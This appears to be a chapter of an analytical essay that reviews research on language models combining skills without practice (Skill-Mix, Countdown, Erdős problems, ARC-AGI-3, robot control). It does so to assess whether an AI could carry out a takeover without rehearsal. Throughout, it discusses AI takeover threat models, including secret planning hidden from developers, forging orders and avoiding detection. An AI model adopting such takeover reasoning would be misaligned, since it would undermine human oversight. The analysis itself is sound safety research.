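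Even without practice on linked problems, the models scored far above Yuan's model, which scored near zero on triples, and a 14-billion-weight model reached 70%. An ordinary mathematics problem already takes several steps, so these models had probably practised combining steps a good deal before they saw any linked problems. The same is surely true of a model that has learned to write whole programs.

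### What the model needs beforehand

Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on combined questions did little to help a model generalise if it had learned only the memory skill or only the reading skill. When the model had learned both, the same training nearly doubled its performance. Other models reached about the same starting score by studying a few combined questions instead of the separate skills, and they gained almost nothing from the training. A model's score on combined questions before reinforcement learning was therefore a poor guide to how much it would learn.

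He and colleagues gave a model a test closer to a real surprise. After it had practised composite tasks, they gave it tasks that also required skills it hadn't practised, such as working in several dimensions or turning a story about clinic appointments into a formal problem. Its performance on these improved only modestly. Recombining old skills and acquiring new ones seem to be quite different abilities, and the success of the other experiments is mostly evidence about recombining. An AI that lacked a skill needed for a takeover would get less help from its experience of combining skills.

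The model also needs to succeed occasionally before it can learn from rewards. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes an experiment on chains of algebra problems. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five brought large improvements if the earlier worked examples included some chains of two. It brought no improvement if the examples included no chains, even though the model could do every part separately. The paper notes that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues, who used no worked examples of combinations before their reinforcement learning.

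A likely explanation is that Yuan's model practised on pairs, which it could sometimes solve by luck or from what it had read about nested functions. A model that starts with chains of three to five may never get one right, and a reward it never receives can't change its behaviour. Kong and colleagues state a similar condition in their theory, that the model must already produce the useful step some of the time. This supports the no-practice objection in one respect, because we can't expect an AI to learn a takeover from rewards for success if it never succeeds at anything similar.

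Researchers also dispute whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or only makes existing ones show up more often. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) addressed this in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by controlling the pretraining as well. Their model learned only invented rules for rewriting symbols, so the researchers knew every kind of example it had seen. After reinforcement learning, it solved held-out problems that it had rarely solved before, even when given far more attempts. It first got better at the single rules, then began to merge several rules into one step and reuse these shortcuts on other problems.

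The results were similar when Qwen3-4B learned to simplify logic circuits. After training, it needed only sixteen attempts to find short solutions that the original model rarely found in 1,024. Some of its shortcuts also worked on a type of pattern that the training had never required. So models sometimes need practice to develop the ability to combine skills, but they can then use that ability on problems they haven't practised.

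### Combinations with awkward shapes

Using the same steps more times is different from arranging them in a new way. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown puzzles to separate the two. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights were trained on puzzles with three or four numbers and tested on puzzles with five and six. With 32 attempts at each puzzle, the models found at least one correct answer for 68% to 75% of the five-number puzzles and 41% to 45% of the six-number puzzles. These figures are less impressive as evidence about an AI takeover, which would have to work the first time.

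To test new arrangements, the researchers removed every puzzle built on the pattern *A* ÷ *B* + *C* from the training data, including longer versions such as *A* ÷ *B* + *C* + *D*. The smallest model still learned to solve such puzzles. Before training, it could already write expressions of this form, but it very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them. Training mostly taught it when to use the pattern.

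Some shapes remained much harder than others. Consider the old puzzle of making 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8. The solution is

8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24.

A language model writes from left to right, so it has to commit to "8 ÷" before it has written the complicated divisor that makes this a good choice. Park and colleagues call this problem a "lookahead bottleneck". The smallest model was right 61% of the time when it used division in this form, compared with 88% when the division had two numbers on each side. The gap was smaller in the largest model, at 80% against 91%.

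It isn't clear how much of this applies to planning in general. The bottleneck didn't appear when the researchers fine-tuned a model on worked solutions, so it depends partly on the training method. However, in their preliminary study of mathematical proofs, a model trained by reinforcement learning also tended to produce proofs that split evenly rather than ones with the hard part at the end. A secret plan may well require steps that make sense only because of something complicated that comes later. If so, an average score over all combinations would overstate an AI's chances.

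### Combining in general and combining in particular

These experiments can separate two kinds of practice. A model can practise combining skills in general, by working on many composite tasks, or it can practise the particular combination it will later need. Only the second kind is a practice run, and it is the only one that is clearly impossible for an AI that wants to take over the world.

General practice at combining skills helps a lot with new combinations. Yuan's model applied it to functions it had never combined, and the models of Zhao and colleagues applied it to whole categories of skill that hadn't appeared in their combined training texts. But practice on the particular combinations adds a lot more. In one of Kong and colleagues' experiments, a model that had finished both stages of training solved 98% of the three-step combinations that were in its training data and 55% of those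 that weren't. For two-step combinations, the figures were 99% and 67%. The new combinations used the same skills and were just as long, so the difference is a fair measure of how much familiarity with a combination helped that model.

Kong and colleagues removed eight of the 24 functions from the reinforcement learning stage, along with every combination that contained them. The model then did worse on combinations that used those functions. Putting the eight functions back as single exercises didn't help much with longer combinations, but putting them back inside combinations did. This doesn't necessarily contradict Yuan's result, since a model can do worse without failing completely. General practice with combinations probably helps somewhat, and practice using a particular skill in some combination helps more.

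Their theory suggests why. Under some idealised assumptions, a model can handle a new combination of skills if its training included a workable example of every junction, meaning every place where particular skills have to fit together. For a takeover, this would be a much weaker requirement than a full rehearsal. An AI that writes software, negotiates contracts and manages projects would have met many of the relevant junctions in ordinary work, though probably not those that involve hiding from its developers while they are looking for it.

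A model can also need little practice. Once Cheng and colleagues' model had both component skills, training on 50 combined questions clearly improved its performance. Training on about 12,800, less than 10% of those available, brought its average accuracy level with that of a model fine-tuned on all of them. However, the fully trained model scored only 18% on questions with unfamiliar relations, and 12,800 attempts is still far more than anyone gets at a takeover.

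In *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) report an even sharper jump. When they added 500 examples that each combined two skills to about 4,000 single-skill examples, the model's score on a test of complex instructions rose from −22.75 to 23.91. GPT-4o scores 59.3 on the same test. Because Wei and colleagues didn't invent the skills, they can't rule out that the model had already seen the test combinations.

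Kong and colleagues disagree with Cheng and colleagues about what a model should learn first. Cheng's model did best when it learned the separate skills and then practised combining them, while Kong's did better when even its first worked examples were combinations. The difference in tasks may explain this. Kong's worked solutions to string problems show the result of every step, so the model can learn the single functions from them. In Cheng's task, a model that sees many questions about the same chain of relations can memorise the chain. Both groups find that reinforcement learning on combinations helps and that leaving out component skills hurts. When Kong and colleagues left four functions out of the worked examples, final accuracy on new three-step combinations fell from 55% to 36%.

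A system can also use general practice to get better at breaking tasks up. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, studied harnesses, the programs that surround a language model and control what it sees. In their preferred harness, the model writes code that cuts a long document into pieces, passes each piece to a fresh copy of the model, and collects the answers, so the model never reads the whole document at once. Each copy gets a short, familiar task even when the whole task is new.

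They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on short tasks and tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times as long. In this harness, its performance on the long tasks rose roughly in step with its performance in training, while the same model without a harness improved less. The method also transferred between subjects. For example, practice at finding documents with a similar writing style helped the model find similar mathematics problems. In another experiment, they trained a model in simplified imitations of individual steps, with fake tools and fake replies, which improved its results by an average of 26.9% across eight difficult benchmarks.

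This counts against the no-practice objection, because an AI could get good at dividing up tasks through legitimate work. But the test tasks had the same structure as the training tasks, and a long document is easy to divide because one piece has little effect on the next. The steps of a takeover would affect each other. For example, if an AI alarmed a government in one step, every later step would become harder.

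### Toy tasks and small models

The tasks in these experiments are tiny. Most have exact rules, one correct answer and no opponent, and nothing changes while the model works out its answer. These features make the experiments trustworthy, because researchers couldn't control the data or check the answers without them. For the same reason, nobody has tested a held-out combination of skills such as persuasion, hacking and logistics with the same rigour.

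Many of the problems also specify which skills to use. A string problem lists the functions in order, so the model only has to carry out the plan. Countdown is more demanding because the model has to find the plan itself, but it has only four operations to choose from and can check its answer before giving it. In a takeover, the AI would have to choose the skills it needed from an enormous range, and often it couldn't check its choice without acting on it.

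Even the new combinations resemble the practised ones. A model trained on *f*(*g*(*x*)) and then tested on *h*(*k*(*x*)) has never practised those two functions together, but it has practised thousands of other nested functions. A takeover might resemble a difficult business project in the same way, or it might be more like the clinic appointments, where practice on composite tasks helped only modestly. We can't tell from these experiments which comparison is better.

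The models are also small, mostly between 1.5 and 30 billion weights, and several were already old when the researchers used them. There are some signs that larger models combine skills more easily. Zhao and colleagues note that GPT-4 could combine five or six language skills while much smaller models struggled with three, and the largest Countdown model had the least trouble with awkward shapes. One exception is in *Composition-RL*, where the 14-billion-weight model did better than the 30-billion one, both with and without practice on linked problems.

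The poor results for single-skill training come from models whose task training included no combinations. But companies now train their most capable models on long programming tasks and other work that requires many skills at once, so these models have already had a lot of general practice at combining skills. Researchers could still teach such a model new functions with meaningless names and hold out the combinations, but they couldn't remove the practice it has already had. To learn how well that practice transfers, they have to give finished models problems new enough that memory is an unlikely explanation for success.

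## Tests of language models on problems they cannot have seen

Outside researchers can't search a model's training data for copies of a test problem, so to test whether the model can do something new, they must choose problems that are very unlikely to be in the data. There are four main ways to do this, and contamination can spoil any of them.

1. Researchers can combine familiar skills at random. If there are enough possible combinations, most of them have never appeared in any text. This fails if a developer trains its model on the same kind of exercise, or if a new combination is nearly the same as an old one.
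2. They can write problems and keep them private. This fails if the problems leak, which is hard to rule out, because testing a company's model usually means sending the problems to the company's computers. A private problem may also turn out to be a published one in disguise.
3. They can use problems that nobody has solved, so that there is no solution to copy. This fails if somebody did solve the problem, in a paper that the researchers have never read.
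4. They can change the rules of a familiar task. This fails if people have written about the changed version too, and once a changed version becomes a well-known test, they will have.

The third kind of failure embarrassed OpenAI in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, then its vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Erdős problems are questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, who left many hundreds of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists them, replied that GPT-5 had found existing papers containing the solutions. The site had called the problems "open" only because Bloom didn't know about those papers.

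### Random combinations of language skills

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) introduced Skill-Mix, the best-known test based on counting. Zhao and colleagues later used a version of it on their fine-tuned models.

Yu and colleagues collected 101 language skills, such as metaphor and the red herring (an irrelevant point that distracts from the question). Each has an entry or listing on Wikipedia, so every model's training data almost certainly covered it. They also chose 100 topics that come up only occasionally in ordinary text, such as duelling. For each question, they drew *k* skills and one topic at random. They gave the model a definition and an example of each skill, but no example of the combination, and told it to write a sensible text on the topic that used all the skills in at most *k* − 1 sentences.

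For one question, GPT-4 had to write a text about duelling that used metaphor, self-serving bias, everyday physics and a statistical syllogism, which is an argument from what is true of most members of a group. In its answer, a duellist calls victory "as certain as an object's fall to the ground", claims to be nimble like most duellists of such renown, and says that only uneven ground could explain a defeat. The answer was one sentence too long, but GPT-4 corrected this when the researchers asked it to check. The researchers tried some four-skill questions themselves and took more than seven minutes over each.

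To see why memory is an unlikely explanation, take a round 100 skills and choose five. The number of possible sets is

(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ÷ (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 75,287,520.

The division is there because the order of the skills doesn't matter. With 100 topics, there are about 7.5 billion possible questions.

That sounds like plenty, but it doesn't prove much by itself, because the training text is also enormous. Yu and colleagues estimated that RedPajama, a public collection of training text, has up to 50 billion sentences. They therefore also had to estimate how often the skills occur. After they removed the 17 most common ones, an average skill appeared in at most 1.44% of short passages and an average topic in at most 0.22%. If skills and topics occur independently of each other, the expected number of passages with five particular skills and one particular topic is at most

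0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000 ≈ 0.07.

At most about 7% of the possible five-skill questions have a matching passage anywhere in the collection. GPT-4 got full marks on 12% of the five-skill questions in this harder version of the test. Even if it had copied an answer for every question that had a match, more than a third of its successes would still have been new combinations. With six skills, the share of questions with a match falls to 0.1%, while GPT-4 succeeded on 8% of the questions, so nearly all its successes must have been new combinations.

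The argument is less secure than it looks. GPT-4's training data are secret and may well be larger than RedPajama. If they were ten times larger, the 7% would become 70% and the five-skill argument would fail. The six-skill argument would still hold, but it relies on at most eight successful combinations, because the researchers tried only 100 of each size. They also checked the independence assumption only for pairs of skills. A textbook chapter on fallacies will contain many of them close together, so some combinations are much more common than the formula implies.

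By the same estimate, an average pair of skills could occur together in as many as ten million passages. So GPT-4 may never have seen five particular skills in one text about duelling, but it had probably seen each pair of them together many times. This fits the theory of Kong and colleagues, in which a model can handle a new combination if it has already seen how the parts join.

In the ordinary version of the test, GPT-4 got full marks on 94% of two-skill questions, 52% of four-skill questions and 29% of six-skill questions. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, then a leading open model, got full marks on 28% of two-skill questions and none of the four-skill questions. These scores are from October 2023 and are weak evidence about current models. They are also inflated, because the researchers gave each model three tries at every question and counted the best one.

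GPT-4's success rate fell from 94% with two skills to 29% with six. The 94% would fit a 97% chance of getting each skill right, and if the skills didn't interfere with each other, GPT-4 would then manage all six about 83% of the time. The difficulty was in fitting them all into the same few sentences.

### Why ordinary text might teach new combinations

Skill-Mix grew out of a mathematical argument in Arora and Goyal's *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023). They wanted to explain how a model could learn skill combinations that its training text doesn't contain.

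They start from scaling laws, which are formulas, fitted to experiments, for how a model's errors shrink as it grows. For one family of models, the average error in predicting the next word is

1.61 + 406.4 ÷ *N*^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ *D*^0.28,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the amount of training text. The 1.61 is there because language is partly unpredictable, even for somebody who understands it perfectly. The rest is excess error, and Arora and Goyal treat it as a measure of misunderstanding. Making both *N* and *D* ten times larger roughly halves it.

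One example is an old puzzle for computers: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A reader has to know something about councils and protests to see that "they" means the councilmen. A model that can't tell will make bad guesses about the words that follow, so getting better at predicting words tends to require getting better at working out what pronouns refer to.

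Arora and Goyal next assume that every piece of text requires a random handful of skills. If a model misreads 10% of texts, then for most skills it misreads roughly 10% of the texts that require them. The same holds for most pairs of skills, since there is no reason for the failures to concentrate on particular pairs. If a larger model makes half as many failures, they therefore roughly halve for most pairs as well as for most single skills. Arora and Goyal use random graph theory to show that ability at combinations improves almost as fast as ability at the skills themselves. According to Yu and colleagues, a model ten times larger can, as a rule of thumb, combine twice as many skills.

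This would have to include combinations of skills that the model never saw. Ten thousand skills, for example, can form more than 400 trillion sets of four, far more than the number of texts in any training collection. A model that is good at even a tenth of these sets must have learned most of that tenth without seeing an example.

This result fits fairly well with the training experiments, even though models in those experiments that had practised skills one at a time usually couldn't combine them. In Arora and Goyal's theory, a model never practises a skill alone, because every text requires several skills at once. Reading text therefore gives the model general practice at combining skills.

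The assumption that skills are mixed at random is doubtful for a takeover. Arora and Goyal measure a model's average understanding of new texts of the kind it trained on. That average can be high even if the model does badly on some rare combinations, as the formula from He and colleagues also implies. Arora and Goyal also note that the tasks that stump models tend to look very different from ordinary text. Their theory is therefore a good reason to expect models to combine skills in many ways, but a weak reason to expect them to succeed at one strange combination chosen in advance.

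### Changed rules and hidden steps

Several negative results suggest that models depend more on familiarity than their scores imply. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues changed the rules of tasks that models did well. One task was addition in base 9, which has no digit 9, so the number after 8 is written 10, and 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89. GPT-4 rarely made mistakes in ordinary two-digit addition but made many more in base 9. Models also did worse at programming when list positions were numbered from one instead of zero, and at chess when the knights and bishops had swapped places. They could often do the changed tasks to some extent, so they weren't only reciting answers, but part of their skill was specific to the usual version.

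People also need more time to add in base 9, and the models of 2023 had little opportunity to work through the steps. Newer models write out long working before they answer, so they can apply an unfamiliar rule one digit at a time, which should make such mistakes much rarer. Base-9 addition has also become a poor test of how models handle new problems, because the paper and discussion of it are now available as training text.

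Writing out the steps also helps when a model has to combine two facts. A model may know that Justin Bieber was born in 1994 and that José María Olazábal won the 1994 Masters golf tournament, yet give the wrong answer when asked who won the Masters in the year Bieber was born. *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap* (Press et al., 2022) found that GPT-3 models failed about 40% of such questions even when they knew both facts, and that this share was no lower for larger models. The models did much better when they could write down the first fact before looking for the second.

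Newer models are better at answering multi-step questions without writing out their reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered about 60% of two-step questions this way, compared with about 10% for GPT-4. Gemini 3 Pro still answered only about a third of three-step questions. This weakness could make it harder for an AI to plan in secret, because its developers might read any plan it had to work out in writing.

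A third negative result is about learning from examples in the prompt. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used tasks from an earlier test suite in which symbols stand for operations. In one task, a star before two words means "replace each word with its opposite", and a hash sign after them means "swap them", so "Rich Humble" with both symbols becomes "Proud Poor". The models had to infer these rules from shuffled examples, some with only the star, some with only the hash sign and some with both, and then solve a new problem with both.

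Examples of the separate skills usually lowered accuracy, although one would expect them to help. When the number of examples for each skill rose from 2 to 30, the average accuracy of one Llama model with 13 billion weights fell by 7.5%. More examples of the combination improved accuracy. The models often carried out only one of the two operations, and seeing more examples of one operation made them more likely to do just that one. Adding the intermediate steps to the combined examples didn't reliably fix this. Performance improved when the researchers rewrote each single-skill example as a combination with a step missing, to show where the skill belonged in the combination.

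This result counts against the idea that extensive experience with component skills is always an advantage, because here it misled the models about what the task was. But the models had to guess that the task combined skills, which an AI making its own plan would already know. The models were also weak. Nine of the twelve dated from 2023, and none was among the strongest available in October 2025, so the result may not hold for the best models of 2026.

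### Private problems with known answers

Research mathematics is a much harder test, and models have improved at it quickly. Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, hired mathematicians to write new problems for FrontierMath and has published only a few of them. The hardest group, Tier 4, contains research-level problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

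Epoch made the corrected set after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the earlier scores partly measured mistakes in the test. OpenAI also paid for much of FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems, though Epoch withheld some. A problem hidden from the public may therefore still be available to the company whose model is being tested.

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, takes more care over this by using problems that its contributors have solved in their own research but never published. OpenAI described its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and noted that at least a couple of the first ten problems had been open for years before their authors solved them. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves and gave the proofs to expert referees, who didn't know which system had written each one. For 7 of the 10 problems,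 at least one system got a passing grade, though any single system may have passed fewer than 7.

Failure on problems like these is informative because someone has already solved them and knows roughly how hard they are. The existence of a human solution also limits what success can show. First Proof's problems have short proofs that an expert found with existing methods, and a model that has read about all those methods may find such proofs easily.

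### Problems that nobody had solved

If nobody has solved a problem, a model can't have read the solution. But failure on such a problem is weaker evidence that the model lacks ability, because the problem might be impossible. Epoch estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems in another of its collections, FrontierMath: Open Problems, have no solution of the kind it asks for.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reduced this difficulty by letting models either prove or disprove each statement. Bloom, the mathematician who had corrected OpenAI's claim, chose 68 statements from the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026. He chose those that seemed most interesting and difficult, and included only problems whose solution a human could publish in a leading journal.

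The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. They could use mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, none later than 2022, but not the internet. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none. One solution cost $218 and took 15 hours, and the other cost $247 and took 16 hours. Astra also solved a third problem in the same run, but that solution cost $405, which was over the limit, so it isn't counted in the official score.

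That third problem, which Erdős had worked on since 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different groups have the same sum. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in a set of n numbers could never be smaller than some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra showed that it can be smaller than any given fraction of 2^n if the set has enough numbers.

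The researchers then made more attempts, often with larger budgets. Astra solved five of the problems at least once:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 1 (the sums problem) | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 |

They made 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems, two to five at each, and none succeeded. Retrying therefore helped with a few problems, but most remained unsolved.

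The two problems that Astra solved every time are the most relevant to the no-practice objection. One premise of the objection is that deep learning becomes reliable at a task only through many tries at that task. Astra succeeded in all ten of its attempts at these two problems, which nobody had solved before. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think its six solutions to problem 74 contain three different arguments, and its four solutions to problem 126 also contain three. It would be hard to explain these differences if Astra were recalling one hidden proof of each result.

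Astra has surely practised on an enormous number of other proofs, as a defender of the objection can point out. The researchers also warn that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas in a new arrangement, and that experts will need time to judge how much is really new. But the dispute over practice is about new arrangements of existing skills. Even if Astra did no more than rearrange existing ideas, it did something that an AI can't do without rehearsal, according to the strong version of the objection.

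The low score partly reflects the need to write proofs in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem, which took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model might find a correct proof but run out of money while translating it. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but as SiliconANGLE points out, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the real problem.

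The score was also soon out of date. By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page (2026). Many of those solutions came from a single release by OpenAI on 6 October. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had solved at least 372 of about 4,000 problems. Each solution took, on average, as much computing power as about three hours of reasoning with OpenAI's public models. The model mostly worked from a single prompt, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

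If all 372 solutions are right, the success rate is about 9%. But only 127 came with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI has already withdrawn three manuscripts without such proofs. The company also hasn't said which problems the model failed on. The mathematician Terence Tao had complained about this kind of reporting earlier in 2026: "Successes are announced and failures are not." The Erdős set is much smaller, but its researchers reported every failure, so its success rate is easier to interpret.

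In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and said he had found it with Claude. Two Lean organisations certified the proof a day later, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is a greater achievement than anything in the Erdős set, but it is weaker evidence about what a model can do unaided, because Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach before Claude went beyond what he could follow.

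### Nothing in the world responds

Astra had Lean available throughout each attempt, so it could check a draft, read the error and try again until its budget ran out. What the researchers counted as one attempt could therefore include any number of failed drafts. Mathematical problems are unusually forgiving to a newcomer because such failures don't make them harder. Astra needed no practice run, but it had ideal conditions for in-episode learning, including plenty of feedback.

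An AI that wanted to seize power would get this kind of feedback for some parts of its plan. For example, it could test its own code by running it. But no program can check whether a general will believe a forged order, or how a government will respond to an attack. To find out, the AI would have to send the order or start the attack, and a mistake could alert the people it was trying to deceive.

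Lean also lets a model check whether a proof is correct before submitting it. That matters because Astra solved some problems every time and never solved many others. An AI that was equally uneven at planning could have one plan that is nearly certain to work and fifty that are hopeless, all of which look reasonable. In a takeover it would have to choose among them without such a check, and the tests in this section don't measure how well a model can do that.

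Skill-Mix and the altered-rule tests don't test how models cope when their actions have consequences, because nothing in a task such as writing about duelling or adding in base 9 changes in response to what the model does. To test this, researchers have to put models in unfamiliar environments, such as the games of ARC-AGI-3, where a model must act before it knows the rules.

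## Agents in unfamiliar games and robot tasks

An agent is an AI system that acts in steps and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. It can therefore improve during a single attempt, just as a cook making a sauce for the first time can taste it halfway through and add salt. This is called in-episode learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights. A language model does it by rereading the growing record of what it has tried and what happened.

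Zero-shot success is harder to interpret when a game allows mistakes. An agent that wins a game it has never seen may have played well from the first move, or it may have blundered for fifty moves before it worked out the rules. Either win counts as zero-shot. But if a single blunder ended the game, only an agent that played well from the start would win.

In the no-practice objection, learning from failure happens between attempts. But an AI that learned fast enough could do some of its learning early in the real attempt, if its first mistakes were small and didn't give it away. So it matters how fast agents learn in unfamiliar surroundings and how many mistakes they make along the way.

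### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI systems, built ARC-AGI-3 to measure this kind of learning. It is a collection of simple video games, each played on a grid of coloured squares with only a few possible actions. Nobody tells the player what the actions do, what the shapes mean or how to win. The player has to try something, watch what changes and guess at the rules. Later levels add complications to the rules the player has already worked out. People can solve all the games.

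An agent doesn't get full marks just for finishing a level. Its score depends on how many actions it used compared with people who were also new to the game:

score for a level = (actions people needed ÷ actions the agent needed)²,

up to a maximum. If people needed 20 actions and the agent needed 40, it gets 25%. If it needed 200, it gets 1%. An agent that tries everything until something works therefore scores close to zero, even if it wins in the end.

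Claude Opus 4.6 had the best AI score, 0.50%, when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, according to the revised version of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). An agent could get that score by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than people needed, or by matching people on most levels and failing the rest.

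Some of this rise may come from practice on similar games. The games behind the official scores aren't public, but the foundation has released others like them, and a developer could generate thousands more and train a model on them. This would give the model general practice at working out rules rather than a practice run at the scored games.

### One model, two scores

Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day, with two different harnesses (the programs around the model). The 62.7% came from the foundation's Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, and the foundation uses this figure to compare models. The 99.9% came from its Provider Adapter harness, which let Astra use features OpenAI had designed for managing a long record.

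The weights were identical, so Astra knew no more about games in one harness than in the other. It probably did better in one because it kept better track of its own experience there. An agent that forgets what it tried forty moves ago has to try it again, and every repeated action lowers its score. Learning within an episode depends on memory as well as cleverness, and an agent's memory depends partly on how its harness is engineered.

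The Next Web ran the headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026). That is a fair complaint about a comparison between companies, but it matters less here because an AI that tried to seize power would also have a harness, presumably the best one it could get. But the lower score is probably the better guide to how an agent would do in a setting that nobody had prepared for it.

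### Robot arms controlled by language models

An agent in ARC-AGI-3 has to discover its goal, whereas a robot is usually given its goal in plain words, and the hard part is carrying it out with an unfamiliar body.

Most models that control robots learn by imitating people, who steer the robot through a task many times. These models often fail when conditions change. *OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) cites two models that succeed more than 90% of the time on a standard set of tasks but scored 0.0% when researchers moved the objects or changed the task.

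Robot models also struggle with new combinations. Yang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scene, Different Task*, give the example of a robot that has seen demonstrations of putting a yellow cube on a yellow plate and a green cube on a green plate. Such a robot often fails when told to put the yellow cube on the green plate, although it has seen each part of the task. One cause is that the model learns to recognise the task from the camera picture, so it hardly needs the instruction. Yang and colleagues reduced the problem by training the model on pictures paired with changed instructions. The no-practice objection applies fairly well to robot models like these.

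In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three general language models control of a simulated two-armed robot on RoboDojo, a public test with 42 tasks. Each model received pictures from three cameras, the positions of the arms, and a description of the task and its stages. It replied with coordinates for the grippers, which ordinary software converted into joint movements. The researchers gave the models no demonstrations and did not fine-tune them.

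Astra succeeded in 22.48% of its 2,100 attempts, while the best of the 40 specialised robot models on the public ranking averaged 19.34%. With the same controls, GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 0.88%, so this ability is recent and not every language model has it.

Astra did best when the hard part was understanding the task. It succeeded 60% of the time at arranging digits to form the largest number, while no specialised model got above 4.7%. But it built a tower of blocks in only 2% of attempts, compared with 78.7% for the best specialised model, and in one failure it knocked the tower over while reaching for the next block. It averaged 4% on tasks that required precision, which look a lot like titotal's backflip.

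Chu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 a terminal on a simulated robot's computer, the robot's documentation and a few basic tools. The agent wrote its own programs to find objects and move the arms, and fixed the programs when something went wrong. Each attempt started with a fresh workspace, so the agent had no record of earlier ones. On seven fairly simple tasks it succeeded 99.0% of the time, compared with 82.6% for programs written by human experts.

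Composite kitchen tasks, which have several parts, were much harder. OpenRUA completed 28.1% of those that a rival robot model hadn't seen in training and 26.3% of those it had. The rival completed only 5.0% of the unseen ones. OpenRUA had practised neither group, so the distinction between seen and unseen tasks didn't apply to it. Its low scores on both groups suggest that composite tasks remain difficult even for an agent that handles simple ones almost perfectly, although the kitchen tests also differ from the simple ones in other ways.

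### Practising simple movements and doing new tasks

*Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How* (Pikus, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot experiment that comes close to directly testing whether practice with component skills is enough. The experiment started with a Qwen model of 27 billion weights, far smaller than the leading models. In 95% of test scenes, the model correctly identified the objects to move, where to put them and in what order. But only 36% of its movement commands were correct. Many specified positions that the arm couldn't reach. On a real robot, the model succeeded in 16.7% of its attempts.

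The researchers then let the model practise in simulation on 40 deliberately simple tasks, such as picking up an object, stacking and turning things over. It learned from its own successes, without demonstrations from a stronger model or data from real robots. Afterwards, 85% of its movement commands were correct, and it succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts at ten tasks on the real robot. It could also pass a test tube from one arm to the other in mid-air and play a winning move in chess with real pieces, although its training had included neither passing between arms nor chess.

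The model had practised the movements in simulation and learned about chess from text and pictures, and it combined the two without rehearsing the combination. According to the strong version of the no-practice objection, this shouldn't have worked. Still, the new tasks mostly needed the same few movements, and the model's harness helped a great deal by using special cameras to measure each object's position in three dimensions and giving the model the measurements.

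Astra also succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts with this harness, but in only 36.7% of attempts at the same tasks with another team's harness. As with ARC-AGI-3, much of the model's apparent limitation came from the harness. A low zero-shot score is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do a task, at least until someone has tried to give it a suitable harness.

### Mistakes on the way to success

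An overall success rate doesn't show how often an agent succeeded by correcting itself. In *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026), Astra had to state the purpose of each movement as it made it, and a second copy of Astra judged whether the movement had achieved that purpose. The analysis covers 12 sets of robot tasks, which Astra attempted without demonstrations or fine-tuning.

At least one action failed in 49.8% of Astra's successful attempts, so Astra would have lost about half of its successes if every failed action had ended the attempt. It succeeded in 75.1% of attempts with no failed actions and 40.3% of those with one or two. It had corrected 57.7% of its failed actions by the end of the attempt.

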